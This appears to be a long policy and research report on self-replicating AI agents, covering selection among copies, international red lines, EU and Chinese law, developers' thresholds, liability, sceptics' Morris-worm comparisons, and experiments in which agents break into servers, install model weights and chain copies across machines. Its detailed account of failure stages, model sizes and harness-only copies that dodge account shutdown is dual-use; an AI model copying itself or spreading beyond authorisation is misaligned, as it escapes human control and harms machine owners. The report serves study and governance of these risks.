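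The same arithmetic applies to families within the population. Imagine that one automaton in a thousand belongs to a family that reads the laws loosely, and that this earns it enough extra money to have 20 per cent more children than the rest. If the children inherit the habit, the family makes up most of the population after 38 generations. This can happen without any automaton wanting it, any founder planning it or any agent having a survival instinct, because the agents that remain are the ones that happened to persist and spread. Hintze's small language models behaved this way when he selected them for reproducing quickly and ended up with a population that soon could not reproduce at all.

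The mechanism requires the habit to pass from parent to child, and changes in the commercial models that all automatons share could outweigh what children inherit through their prompts. The figure of 38 generations is therefore an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast.

In COAI's account, Wen's supporters answer that people are the customers, so agents that harm people will lose business and die, and selection will favour the useful ones. COAI replies that this works only while people do most of the buying. Under the second law, automatons must create value for "humans and other agents", so an automaton can earn its living from other automatons. COAI connects this with the "gradual disempowerment" thesis of Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and buyers. If agents take over those roles,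 governments and markets have less reason to serve people. This concern applies to an economy full of capable agents, and COAI accepts that the present automatons probably can't do serious harm. A more immediate problem with relying on customers is that they punish an agent for bad service but have no reason to punish it for harming strangers.

Requiring human approval changes which agents spread. A farmer who decides which animals breed can keep a docile herd even if aggressive animals would have more offspring in the wild, and a person who approves each copy can influence agents in a similar way. But agents would then compete for approval, and those that wrote the most persuasive requests would spread. One of Ulrich's scenarios involves companion chatbots that seek resources and shape their users' emotional bonds, and those users would be very poor judges of whether to approve another copy.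 The person who launched an automaton may not be much better, because they may profit from its growth. The argument from selection therefore supports requiring approval specifically from someone who has information from outside the agent and no share in its earnings.

### The red line

Scientists had proposed a permission rule well before Wen published his software. On 10 and 11 March 2024, researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* rules out any AI that could "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and applies the same rule to the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among the signatories, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers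 In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

The extension matters because it covers agents that create a new system without really copying themselves. An agent running on a hosted model crosses the line if it installs someone else's open-weight model and the new system is about as capable as the agent. An automaton's child would count for the same reason, even though no weights are copied.

Other parts of the wording are harder to accept. The signatories asked for approval *and* assistance, so an agent that adds servers to a busy website with the owner's permission breaks the rule if no human helps. They also wrote that no system should "be able to" copy itself, which rules out the ability as well as the act. If that is read literally, developers broke the rule some time ago, because almost any agent with a command line can copy files. Air and colleagues have since shown agents carrying out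 the whole process on machines set up for the purpose.

Later versions of the rule are easier to apply. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asks developers to show their national authorities that their systems "will not cross" the Beijing red lines. This requirement concerns what a system does. An article from the World Economic Forum (2025) lists "unauthorized self-replication" among behaviours that AI systems must avoid, so it does not rule out copying that somebody has allowed. This rule is better, but the difficulty is now in deciding what counts as "unauthorized", since Wen could say that the launcher authorised every descendant in advance.

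None of these statements binds anyone. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments at the United Nations to agree on binding red lines (CGTN, 2025). The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists loss of control as one of seven areas that participants said need red lines, but not everyone agreed on the specific lines in the report.

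### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest towards addressing self-replication in law. Recital 110 of its AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, lists "making copies of themselves" among the risks that the most capable general-purpose models may pose. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* is therefore mistaken in claiming that the Act does not specifically address self-replication. Companies that sign the code of practice for these general-purpose models, published in July 2025, agree to assess four kinds of large-scale risk. One is loss of control, and the code lists self-replication among its possible causes.

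A company that follows the code has to test for the risk, decide beforehand how much of it is acceptable, put safeguards in place and report to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't ban copying without permission, and its duties fall on companies that develop very large models. Conway Research gave the automaton the means to copy itself, but it built its harness around other companies' models, so the duties fall on Anthropic and OpenAI instead.

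In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued "Implementation Opinions" on AI agents. Demystify appears to be referring to this document when, writing about the experiments by Air and colleagues, it describes draft Chinese rules as an attempt to build guardrails for agents' ability to copy themselves. The document was not a draft, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) describes it as jointly issued. The passage that Demystify quotes gives users the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and the "final decision-making power" over them. This is close to a general permission rule that would cover copying. But it assumes that the agent has a user, and a copy of a copy may not have one.

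China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, included self-replication in a description of how AI might one day escape control, alongside acquiring outside resources and seeking power. The framework is guidance, and the passage describes a risk without forbidding anything. The government issued version 3.0 in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks that worry researchers at Anthropic.

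### Why the companies moved their thresholds

The big AI developers also have their own rules for which model abilities would require stronger safeguards. Self-replication used to be prominent in those rules.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: early signs of autonomous replication call for stronger safeguards | October 2024: a "checkpoint" for autonomous work in general, which leads to further testing |
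| OpenAI | December 2023: replication falls under a tracked category, model autonomy | April 2025: replication becomes a research category, with no threshold attached |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: a threshold for acquiring resources and running copies | February 2025: no replication threshold, but new levels for reasoning that could undermine human control |

Google DeepMind's original threshold applied to a model able to acquire resources and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents", a description that oddly resembles the automaton. Nine months later, the company had removed the threshold.

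Live in the Future argues that Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed their rules almost exactly as agents became better at replicating, during the twelve months to May 2026. Both companies did relax their rules, but before that period began. OpenAI made its change in April 2025, and Anthropic made its important change in October 2024. The article also reports that Anthropic dropped replication from its thresholds in February 2026, but by its own account replication had stopped being a trigger in late 2024.

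There is a reasonable case for what the companies did. OpenAI reserves its tracked categories for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible, and it judged that replication did not yet qualify. Copying also does no harm by itself. A model that can evade human monitoring or do AI research unaided is more worrying than one that can only set up a server, and a company that watches for the first two abilities might expect to notice the third in the process.

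Ulrich thinks that populations of software could gather computing budgets and legal leverage even if no member were generally intelligent. A model could fall well short of the thresholds for research or for evading oversight and still be able to run an automaton that covers its own costs and copies itself. If so, the companies have stopped using a trigger that would have covered this case.

Even the older thresholds did not require permission for each copy. They governed what a company had to do before it released a model. Once the model is on sale, a customer who uses it to run a family of automatons does not cross any of these thresholds, regardless of the company's terms of use.

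### Who answers for an agent without an operator

Someone who loses money to an automaton cannot sue it, because the law treats software as a thing. They have to find a person or company to hold responsible, which could be the person who launched the automaton, Conway Research, the model's provider or the company that owns the server.

COAI thinks this is where the automaton most undermines existing law. Rules such as the EU's AI Act rest on the assumption that some provider or deployer can be held to account, which COAI says the design "deliberately dissolves". That overstates the difficulty for a first-generation automaton. Someone chose to run it, wrote its genesis prompt and put money in its wallet, probably hoping for a profit, and a court would have little trouble finding that person responsible for its use. COAI also mentions that the software's licence disclaims all warranties, but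 the disclaimer affects people who take the software under that licence. A stranger whom an automaton defrauds never agreed to it.

Lawmakers and judges have also been limiting the defense that an AI acted by itself. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI that exists only as software. A victim must show both harm and fault by the provider. But under the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to its users.

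From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules cover software, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. But the rules exclude free, open-source software supplied outside a business, and they compensate injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss. Both limits could apply to the automaton, which is open-source and most likely to cause financial harm. Conway Research sells hosting for it, so a court could well have to decide whether the software is supplied commercially.

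COAI's point applies most strongly to later generations. Suppose an automaton's great-grandchild cheats a customer. The person who launched the original automaton wrote none of the great-grandchild's instructions, may not know it exists and can say that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The software records the family tree, so an investigator could in principle trace the line back to the original. But the record only links wallets to other wallets. Each automaton also registers an identity on a blockchain, which shows that it is the same agent over time but doesn't reveal who is behind it. Wu Shuo Blockchain notes that payment without accounts or identity checks leaves liability unresolved, and that an agent's creator may be another agent, or a person who has in effect disappeared.

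In Ulrich's third scenario, trading bots operate through limited liability companies attached to DAOs, organisations that run largely on blockchain code. A victim could sue such a company but could recover no more than its assets, and an automaton close to its critical tier owns almost nothing.

The most practical argument for a permission rule may be that it would help victims establish who is responsible for harm. If each copy needs a named person's approval, a victim knows whom to look for. If a copy was made without approval, making it was already a breach, and the victim doesn't have to prove which prompt in which generation went wrong. The Chinese commentary on the duty of care suggests that a court might reach the same result without a new rule, by treating the decision to let an agent copy itself unsupervised as the fault.

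COAI would let small agents run freely and require human review only when the number of copies, the money involved or the influence on a market passed a set limit, rather than requiring approval every time. It also proposes a public register showing which copies descend from which, and caps on the money and computing power that one lineage may control. It suggests that regulators should be able to shut down whole populations of copies, though it admits that this power is troubling in a free democracy. COAI's limits fit ordinary practice better than the Beijing wording does. A business could approve up to ten copies for a month, and its agent could then add servers on a busy night without asking again.

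Enforcing a permission rule depends mostly on companies that sell services to agents. A hosting firm can refuse a server to an agent that can't name the person who approved it, and a model provider can refuse the agent's requests. But an agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's machines buys from neither. If it copies itself onto other machines that the same person owns, only that person can enforce the rule.

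## The view that the danger is overstated

Several security specialists think an AI agent that copied itself across other people's machines would face much the same defences as any other intruder. They aren't defending Wen, whose automatons rent servers from willing sellers. Most were responding to the experiments that Air and colleagues published in May 2026, or to a study of small models by two Anthropic researchers that October.

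Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security (breaking into systems to find their weaknesses), accepted that Air and colleagues were probably the first to show a model exploiting flaws to copy itself onto a new server, but he didn't find it earth-shattering. "Malware has been moving copies of itself around for decades," he told The Guardian, as quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who builds AI systems and works at a business school, called the agent "more a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. After the October study, Bonifacic (2026) likewise judged the threat "less novel than it seems" in the Engadget feature *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*

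They are right that self-spreading software is old. Whether that is reassuring depends on how defenders coped with it.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the internet, then a research network of just over 60,000 computers. Many sites reported it within an hour. By early the next morning it was on thousands of machines, and it reportedly reached up to 6,000, about a tenth of the network, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The worm got in mainly through two flaws in widely used system software and weak passwords.

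The worm did no permanent damage, but it clogged the machines it reached. Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack* traces this to a design mistake. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but 14 per cent of the time it copied itself anyway. A machine revisited 50 times would pick up about seven extra copies, each slowing it further.

According to Purdue cyberTAP, Keith Bostic at Berkeley and Gene Spafford at Purdue helped send out patches early on 3 November. Within two days, most sites had removed the worm, largely thanks to university computer experts. Morris had asked a friend at Harvard to post an anonymous apology with instructions for disabling the worm, but few people saw it before they had worked out a fix themselves.

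The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then funded the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. Make Tech Easier describes the team as the first organisation set up specifically to handle internet security incidents. GAO wanted the government to go further and create a central body for internet security, because sites had struggled to share information and distribute fixes. It also warned that prosecution might be difficult, since nobody had yet tested the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 on a case like this. But a court convicted Morris under the Act and sentenced him to probation, a fine and 400 hours of community service.

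The Morris worm of 1988 is a good precedent for the sceptics. Nobody controlled it and it infected perhaps a tenth of the internet, but people working without a central plan removed most of it in two days. Defenders today also have a security industry to help them.

But GAO also reported that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage, so the outcome was mild partly because of what Morris had chosen to write. Stopping the worm also didn't end the neglect that had let it in. Intruders later broke into several sites through a known flaw, in one case because the site had not installed a fix it already had. Morris himself couldn't recall his program once he regretted releasing it. Someone who launched self-copying agents could be just as unable to stop them, unless the copies depended on something that person could withdraw.

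### What changes when the worm can adapt

Bostic and Spafford could help thousands of sites at once because the same patches worked against every copy of the worm. Defenders lose much of this advantage against an agent that devises a new approach for each machine. Such an agent can also cope with unfamiliar hardware. The October study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

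A sceptic can answer that an adaptable agent still mostly uses weaknesses that defenders know about. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos on an earlier case, in which attackers used Claude to automate break-ins. He said there was "nothing new to defend against", only less time to do it. That is fair for known flaws, but The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that models such as Anthropic's Mythos are finding thousands of serious flaws that nobody knew about. Defenders can use the same models to find those flaws first, so a lot depends on how quickly owners install the fixes, which may take a bank days and may never happen on a cheap television box.

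A better argument for the sceptics is that the agents would spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of devices running a small self-copying model to double only every few days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would take more than five weeks to become 6,000, whereas the Morris worm reached thousands of machines overnight in 1988. Defenders would have much longer to respond, provided that somebody noticed. People noticed the Morris worm quickly because it brought major research centres to a halt, but a television box that runs slowly is much less likely to alarm anyone.

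### Soft targets

O'Reilly's main criticism of the May experiment was that its test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". The researchers had planted the weaknesses for the agents to find, and he thought the results might look far less frightening in a real company with "even a medium level of monitoring".

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, was harsher about the October study. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his objections that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the instructions told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The experiment "was engineered to succeed", he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's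 Brandon Vigliarolo made similar complaints, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

Kurtzer is right about the headline, because the experiment did not show a small model moving itself from device to device and continuing from there. The simulated devices were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server. Zhou and Freeman disclose this and call their result an upper bound on real-world success because of the missing logins.

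The criticism is weaker against the study by Air and colleagues, where the agents had to find the weaknesses themselves and their copies went on to attack more machines. Still, the researchers told the agents which machines to attack and accept that strong defences would stop most attempts immediately.

Easy tests are still useful because they show whether an agent can complete the whole sequence of steps, though they don't measure how often it would break into a well-run bank. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the network using only two software flaws and some bad passwords. A self-copying agent could likewise spread without breaking into any well-defended company if there were enough neglected machines that could run its model. O'Reilly's objection is therefore strongest for large companies and has little bearing on household devices that nobody monitors.

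Kurtzer's complaint that the programs were following orders addresses the worry that an agent will decide to spread by itself, but not the worry that a person will order it to. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks are the more realistic danger in the near term. He may well be right, but a criminal's agent could be as hard to recall as Morris's worm was.

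### Heavy files and scarce chips

O'Reilly also pointed to the size of the models, saying that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be like swinging a ball and chain around a china shop. Watkins thinks a model as powerful as Mythos needs too much computing power to feasibly copy itself at present.

The difficulty depends heavily on what the agent has to move. The times below assume a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is common in offices, with no other traffic. The first row uses Nolan's figure of 5 trillion parameters for some of the largest models, at two bytes per parameter.

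| What has to move | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One of the largest models | 10 terabytes | 22 hours |
| The weight file that Casanova-Mazet describes from the May experiment | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes |
| A 27-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight | 54 gigabytes | 7 minutes |
| The same model compressed to half a byte per weight | 13.5 gigabytes | 2 minutes |

O'Reilly's argument is very strong for the first row of the table and good for the second. It gets weaker further down, because many companies routinely move 13-gigabyte files.

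The size of the smallest model that can copy itself is therefore what matters, and it has been shrinking. In tests by Palisade Research, which ran the May experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters copied itself in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts. The newer Qwen3.6, with 27 billion, succeeded in 33 per cent while running on a single data-centre chip. Two models from one company don't establish a trend, but Zhou and Freeman looked at how fast small open-weight models in general have been improving. They roughly estimate that by the end of 2026 one will match GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model that completed the whole copying cycle in their tests. This assumes that progress continues at its historical rate.

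Getting the model to run at a useful speed is harder than moving it. Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, each costing about $55. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. If breaking into a machine and setting up a copy took 50,000 tokens, the boxes would need about a day and a half, and all 15 would have to stay connected throughout. So the need for scarce chips still protects us a good deal, though less than it did when only the largest models could carry out such a break-in.

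One sceptical argument should hold for longer, which is that defenders can use a bigger model than the small one they are hunting. Even if small models become capable, the argument holds as long as they remain weaker than the defenders' models and defenders can reach the infected machines.

### Cutting off a hosted model

An agent that runs on a hosted model seems much easier to stop, because the provider can close the accounts its copies use. This applies to automatons as Conway Research built them, and it is probably the best reason to stay calm about them for now.

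*Personality Self-Replicators*, an Alignment Forum post about agents such as OpenClaw, offers the best reply to the argument that an agent's files are too large to copy unnoticed. The instructions, memory and other text that make one of these agents distinctive fit in files of about 50 kilobytes. A transfer that small would probably go unnoticed, so the argument doesn't hold for these agents.

*Personality Self-Replicators* expects the early cases to run on the leading commercial models, so providers could still cut them off. But a provider would have to tell the copies apart from paying customers who run almost identical software. If the copies can buy access from several companies, all of those companies have to act, which requires the kind of coordination that GAO found missing in 1988. As open-weight models improve, copies could also start running their own models, leaving no account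 to close. The argument that providers can cut off the copies therefore depends, like the argument about scarce chips, on how large a model the agent needs, and that is changing.

### Copies without power

The last sceptical argument is that an agent able to copy itself is not necessarily able to do anything important with the copies. This would hold even if good models could run on a phone. The Morris worm infected up to 6,000 computers but could not earn money, make a plan or defend itself against the people removing it. If an agent can't break into a well-run company, a thousand copies of it may not be able to either.

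Researchers who study replication largely agree. Live Science cites work from September 2025 in which researchers argue that an agent's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy. Black and colleagues treat getting onto new machines as only one of four abilities an agent would need to replicate in the wild.

But numbers can sometimes make up for a lack of skill. Criminals have long used networks of hijacked computers, each weak on its own, to knock large websites offline. Copies of an agent could do more varied work, since each could take on a different task if its hardware was fast enough. Having many copies would also make the group harder to remove. *Personality Self-Replicators* adds that selection among the copies could make the problem escalate quickly. However, it considers such agents unlikely to threaten humanity's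 existence and compares their probable harm to that of computer viruses.

The sceptics therefore have a strong case against the most dramatic predictions. Anyone who thinks self-copying agents could take over has to explain how the copies would gain money or influence, and a successful copy doesn't show that. The sceptics' case is weaker against a warning of expensive, persistent malware, which would need neither money nor influence. Watkins ranks self-replicating AI below ransomware, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers, but he regards the May experiment as a warning about where those threats are heading. Although Casanova-Mazet spoke of a worm with a planner, he told Live Science that the "genuinely new" part was the trajectory.

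## Can AI agents copy themselves from start to finish?

Since late 2024, researchers have repeatedly tested whether AI agents can produce working copies of themselves. With no help, an agent would have to find a computer, gain access to it, move its files there and get them running, and the copy would have to be able to do the same. In the early experiments, the researchers did most of this work beforehand. They have since left more of it to the agent, so success rates from 2024 and 2026 measure different things.

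### The Fudan experiments

At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Google were reporting the lowest level of self-replication risk for o1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, two of their leading models. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two less capable models could already copy themselves. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, used open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. They connected each model to a harness that let it run commands, then told it to copy itself. Llama produced a separate running copy in 50 per cent of trials and Qwen in 90 per cent.

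The agents had a big head start because they already had access to the computer and to their own weights, so they didn't have to rent a machine or break into one. They still had to complete roughly 30 steps of finding files, copying them and starting programs, which language models do well. The team also ran few trials, so the gap between 50 and 90 per cent is weak evidence of a real difference between the two models. Freiberger, in *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate*, presents the better result as a 90 per cent success rate for open-source models in general, but two models are too few to support that claim.

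Pan and colleagues also claimed much more than their results showed. They describe agents making a chain of copies, though it is unclear how often this worked, and warn that AI systems could "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings". An agent copying files on a computer it was given is not evidence that AI systems could do this.

The group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), widened the test to 32 AI systems, of which 11 succeeded. One of the successful models, a Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, copied itself in 70 per cent of trials, according to Air and colleagues. It is less than half the size of the two models from 2024 but, like them, it had direct access to the machine it was copying itself to.

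The follow-up also tries to explain why the companies' evaluations had found so little. Those evaluations split replication into subtasks, and the evaluators concluded that models still lacked the creativity, planning, problem-solving and persistence to finish some of them. The Fudan group tested the whole job as one task and says it required the same kinds of skill. That may well be true, but a task can require planning and persistence without requiring much of either. Both findings can be true, because the models of early 2025 could complete an easy version of the whole job while failing some of the harder parts.

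### Testing the parts separately

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench to test subtasks of self-copying. The suite's 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four abilities, from obtaining resources to staying on a new machine. Black and colleagues evaluated seven leading models on it in 2025.

The models did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for example at navigating a cloud provider's interface, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up a copy that would last. In one of the harder tasks, "Recursive Replication", an agent must deploy copies of itself across a network, and a copy must then be able to do the same. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

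The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families. This sounds closer to the finish than it was, because the score gives the model ten tries at each task and counts the task as solved if any of them works. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in ten = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If p is 7 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 52 per cent, so a model can fail 93 times in 100 and still pass. Whether ten tries is too generous depends on what happens after a failure. If the first attempt alerts an administrator, the agent may not get a second, but if the agent can start again unnoticed, it loses only time.

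An agent can also score well on each part of the process and still be unlikely to complete the whole. If it had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would pass all four only 13 per cent of the time. Real stages aren't independent, and an agent can often repair an earlier mistake, so the true figure could be higher. Black and colleagues say that passing every component would not guarantee replication from start to finish.

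The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, as cited by Air and colleagues, shows replication ability rising from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. An overall percentage doesn't show which skills improved. If models went from fair to excellent at renting servers, the total would rise a lot even if they stayed poor at keeping a copy alive, which is the main obstacle.

### Breaking in and installing a copy

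Palisade Research's experiment of May 2026 combined the steps and added the break-in that Fudan had left out. In the main version, each trial used two isolated compartments on one server, joined by a private network. One held the agent and the files it had to copy. The other ran a small website with one deliberate weakness. The agent received the target's address and ordinary command-line tools, and was told only to break in and install a working model with its harness. It had to find the weakness itself, without help after the start. Air and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the newly installed model answered requests.

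The table gives the results for this first step, from the original machine to one target.

| Model | Weights it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
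| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The most quoted figure, 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, is how often Claude installed a Qwen model, not how often it copied itself. The figure is a good measure of how well an agent can do the work of replication. But Qwen3.5-122B succeeded at the same job in 19 per cent of runs, so the installed model would have been much worse than Claude at making the next copy. Only the Qwen models in the lower rows replicated themselves in the full sense.

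The headline percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. This makes sense for measuring ability, particularly with open-weight models, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. But a criminal using a hosted model would run into those refusals. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and succeeded in 15 per cent of all runs, including refusals.

Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B "already matches" GPT-5.4, since both reached 33 per cent, but the two models had different tasks and harnesses. GPT-5.4 had to move about 119 gigabytes of another model's weights, while Qwen3.6-27B had to move its own, which are less than half that size. The Qwen agents also handed the copying over to a second agent, whereas the hosted models did everything in one session. Even so, a model small enough for a single data-centre chip did the whole job in a third of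 its attempts.

The percentages are rough because each model had only a few dozen runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 65 to 90 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 20 to 50 per cent for GPT-5.4. Opus 4 succeeded twice and GPT-5 never did, but that difference is too small to rank them. But the improvement within each family is far too large to be due to chance. Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent between models released nine months apart, and GPT's rose from 0 to 33 per cent in seven months.

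#### Where the runs failed

The researchers recorded how far each run got, and for the three Claude models this explains the jump.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Moved the weights there | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model software | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got answers from the new model | 2 | 6 | 29 |

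Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all broke in almost every time. Opus 4 then usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 mostly transferred them but failed to get the model working, and Opus 4.6 did both. In this experiment, the models improved over nine months at moving very large files and configuring software, which have little to do with hacking. The targets were so easy to break into that the experiment could hardly have shown an improvement in hacking.

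The open-weight models had a different weak point. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs it attempted, but the second agent got going in only 15 of those. Air and colleagues attribute most stalls after the handover to a lack of room in the model's short-term memory or a lack of time for the transfer, "rather than capability limits". That is a bit generous, because an agent that forgets what it was doing halfway through a long job lacks an ability the job requires. Raizada and colleagues also named retaining context as one of the main obstacles to persistent self-replication. A better harness can help, however, and the Palisade team did not tune theirs for any open-weight model, so someone who did might get higher success rates.

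### From one copy to a chain

To test whether a copy could make another, Air and colleagues saved the state of a target machine after a successful copy and used it as the starting point for an attack on a new target with a different weakness. They tested only Qwen models in these later steps, which the paper calls hops. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first hop, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third.

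The decline is hard to interpret because each generation faced a different target. The copies had the same weights as their parent, so they can't have become less intelligent. At the second hop they took control of the target in 94 per cent of runs, more often than the original had, and most of the decline came in the copying that followed. One possible reason is that each copy was working from a machine its parent had set up, and agents leave machines less tidy than researchers do.

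Multiplying the three rates gives a single agent, with one try per hop, about a one in a thousand chance of completing all three hops. The experiment did not reflect these odds because the researchers continued only from the saved states of successful runs. They also tested a version in which the chain had to launch its own next step without help from the testing software. This version produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B.

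The most impressive demonstration used the newer Qwen3.6-27B. The team rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put a different security weakness on each of the last three. They then gave one instruction to an agent on the first machine. The agent broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and started it. That copy did the same on the third machine, and the new copy there did the same on the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, a little under an hour per copy, with no further human input. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

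That run proves chain replication is possible, but Air and colleagues give no success rate for it. If each hop succeeded 33 per cent of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did at the first target, three in a row would succeed about one time in 27. Each machine was also set up so that the agent could reach the next one under the same name, so the copies did not have to search for a target.

A low success rate need not stop a population of agents from growing, provided that each agent gets enough tries. In terms of R, the average number of children per agent:

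R = targets each agent gets to try × success rate per target

At a success rate of 33 per cent, four targets give an R of 1.3, which means growth. At 6 per cent, an agent would need 17 targets for R to exceed 1. Palisade did not measure the first factor, the number of suitable targets an agent finds. A suitable target has to be reachable over the internet, weak enough to enter and equipped with a data-centre chip, and few machines meet all three conditions. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

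They also acknowledge that the targets were easy. Each had one simple weakness, lacked the firewalls and intrusion alarms that a company would normally run, and stored login details in a place where real websites rarely keep them. O'Reilly's description, "soft jelly", is fair. The newest hosted models in the test date from February and March 2026, so we can't directly infer from their results how stronger models, such as Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's Astra, would perform.

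### A week on a simulated company network

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment that filled part of this gap. The team, mainly from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built an isolated network of 33 machines to resemble a company's, with servers, office computers and small connected devices, and planted a common weakness in each machine. They released a worm driven by an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics chip, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

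Unlike Palisade's agents, this worm had to explore the network to find out what was there. On average it took control of 23.1 of the 33 machines, or 70 per cent, and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent. The paper gives 73.8 per cent for the first figure, which appears to be a share of the weaknesses the worm identified. The longest line of copies had seven generations, and the average was about five. The worm also read published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, so defenders can't rely much on a model's knowledge going out of date.

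The worm put a copy on nearly nine in ten of the machines it took over, compared with about three in ten for Qwen3.5-122B in Palisade's first hop. This must be largely because most of the worm's copies were much smaller. It installed the model only on machines with a suitable chip. Elsewhere it installed just the harness, which sent its queries to a model on a machine the worm already controlled. This arrangement falls between a self-contained copy and one that depends on a hosted model. No company could cut off these copies by closing an account, but a copy on an ordinary office computer stops working if it loses contact with every machine that has a suitable chip.

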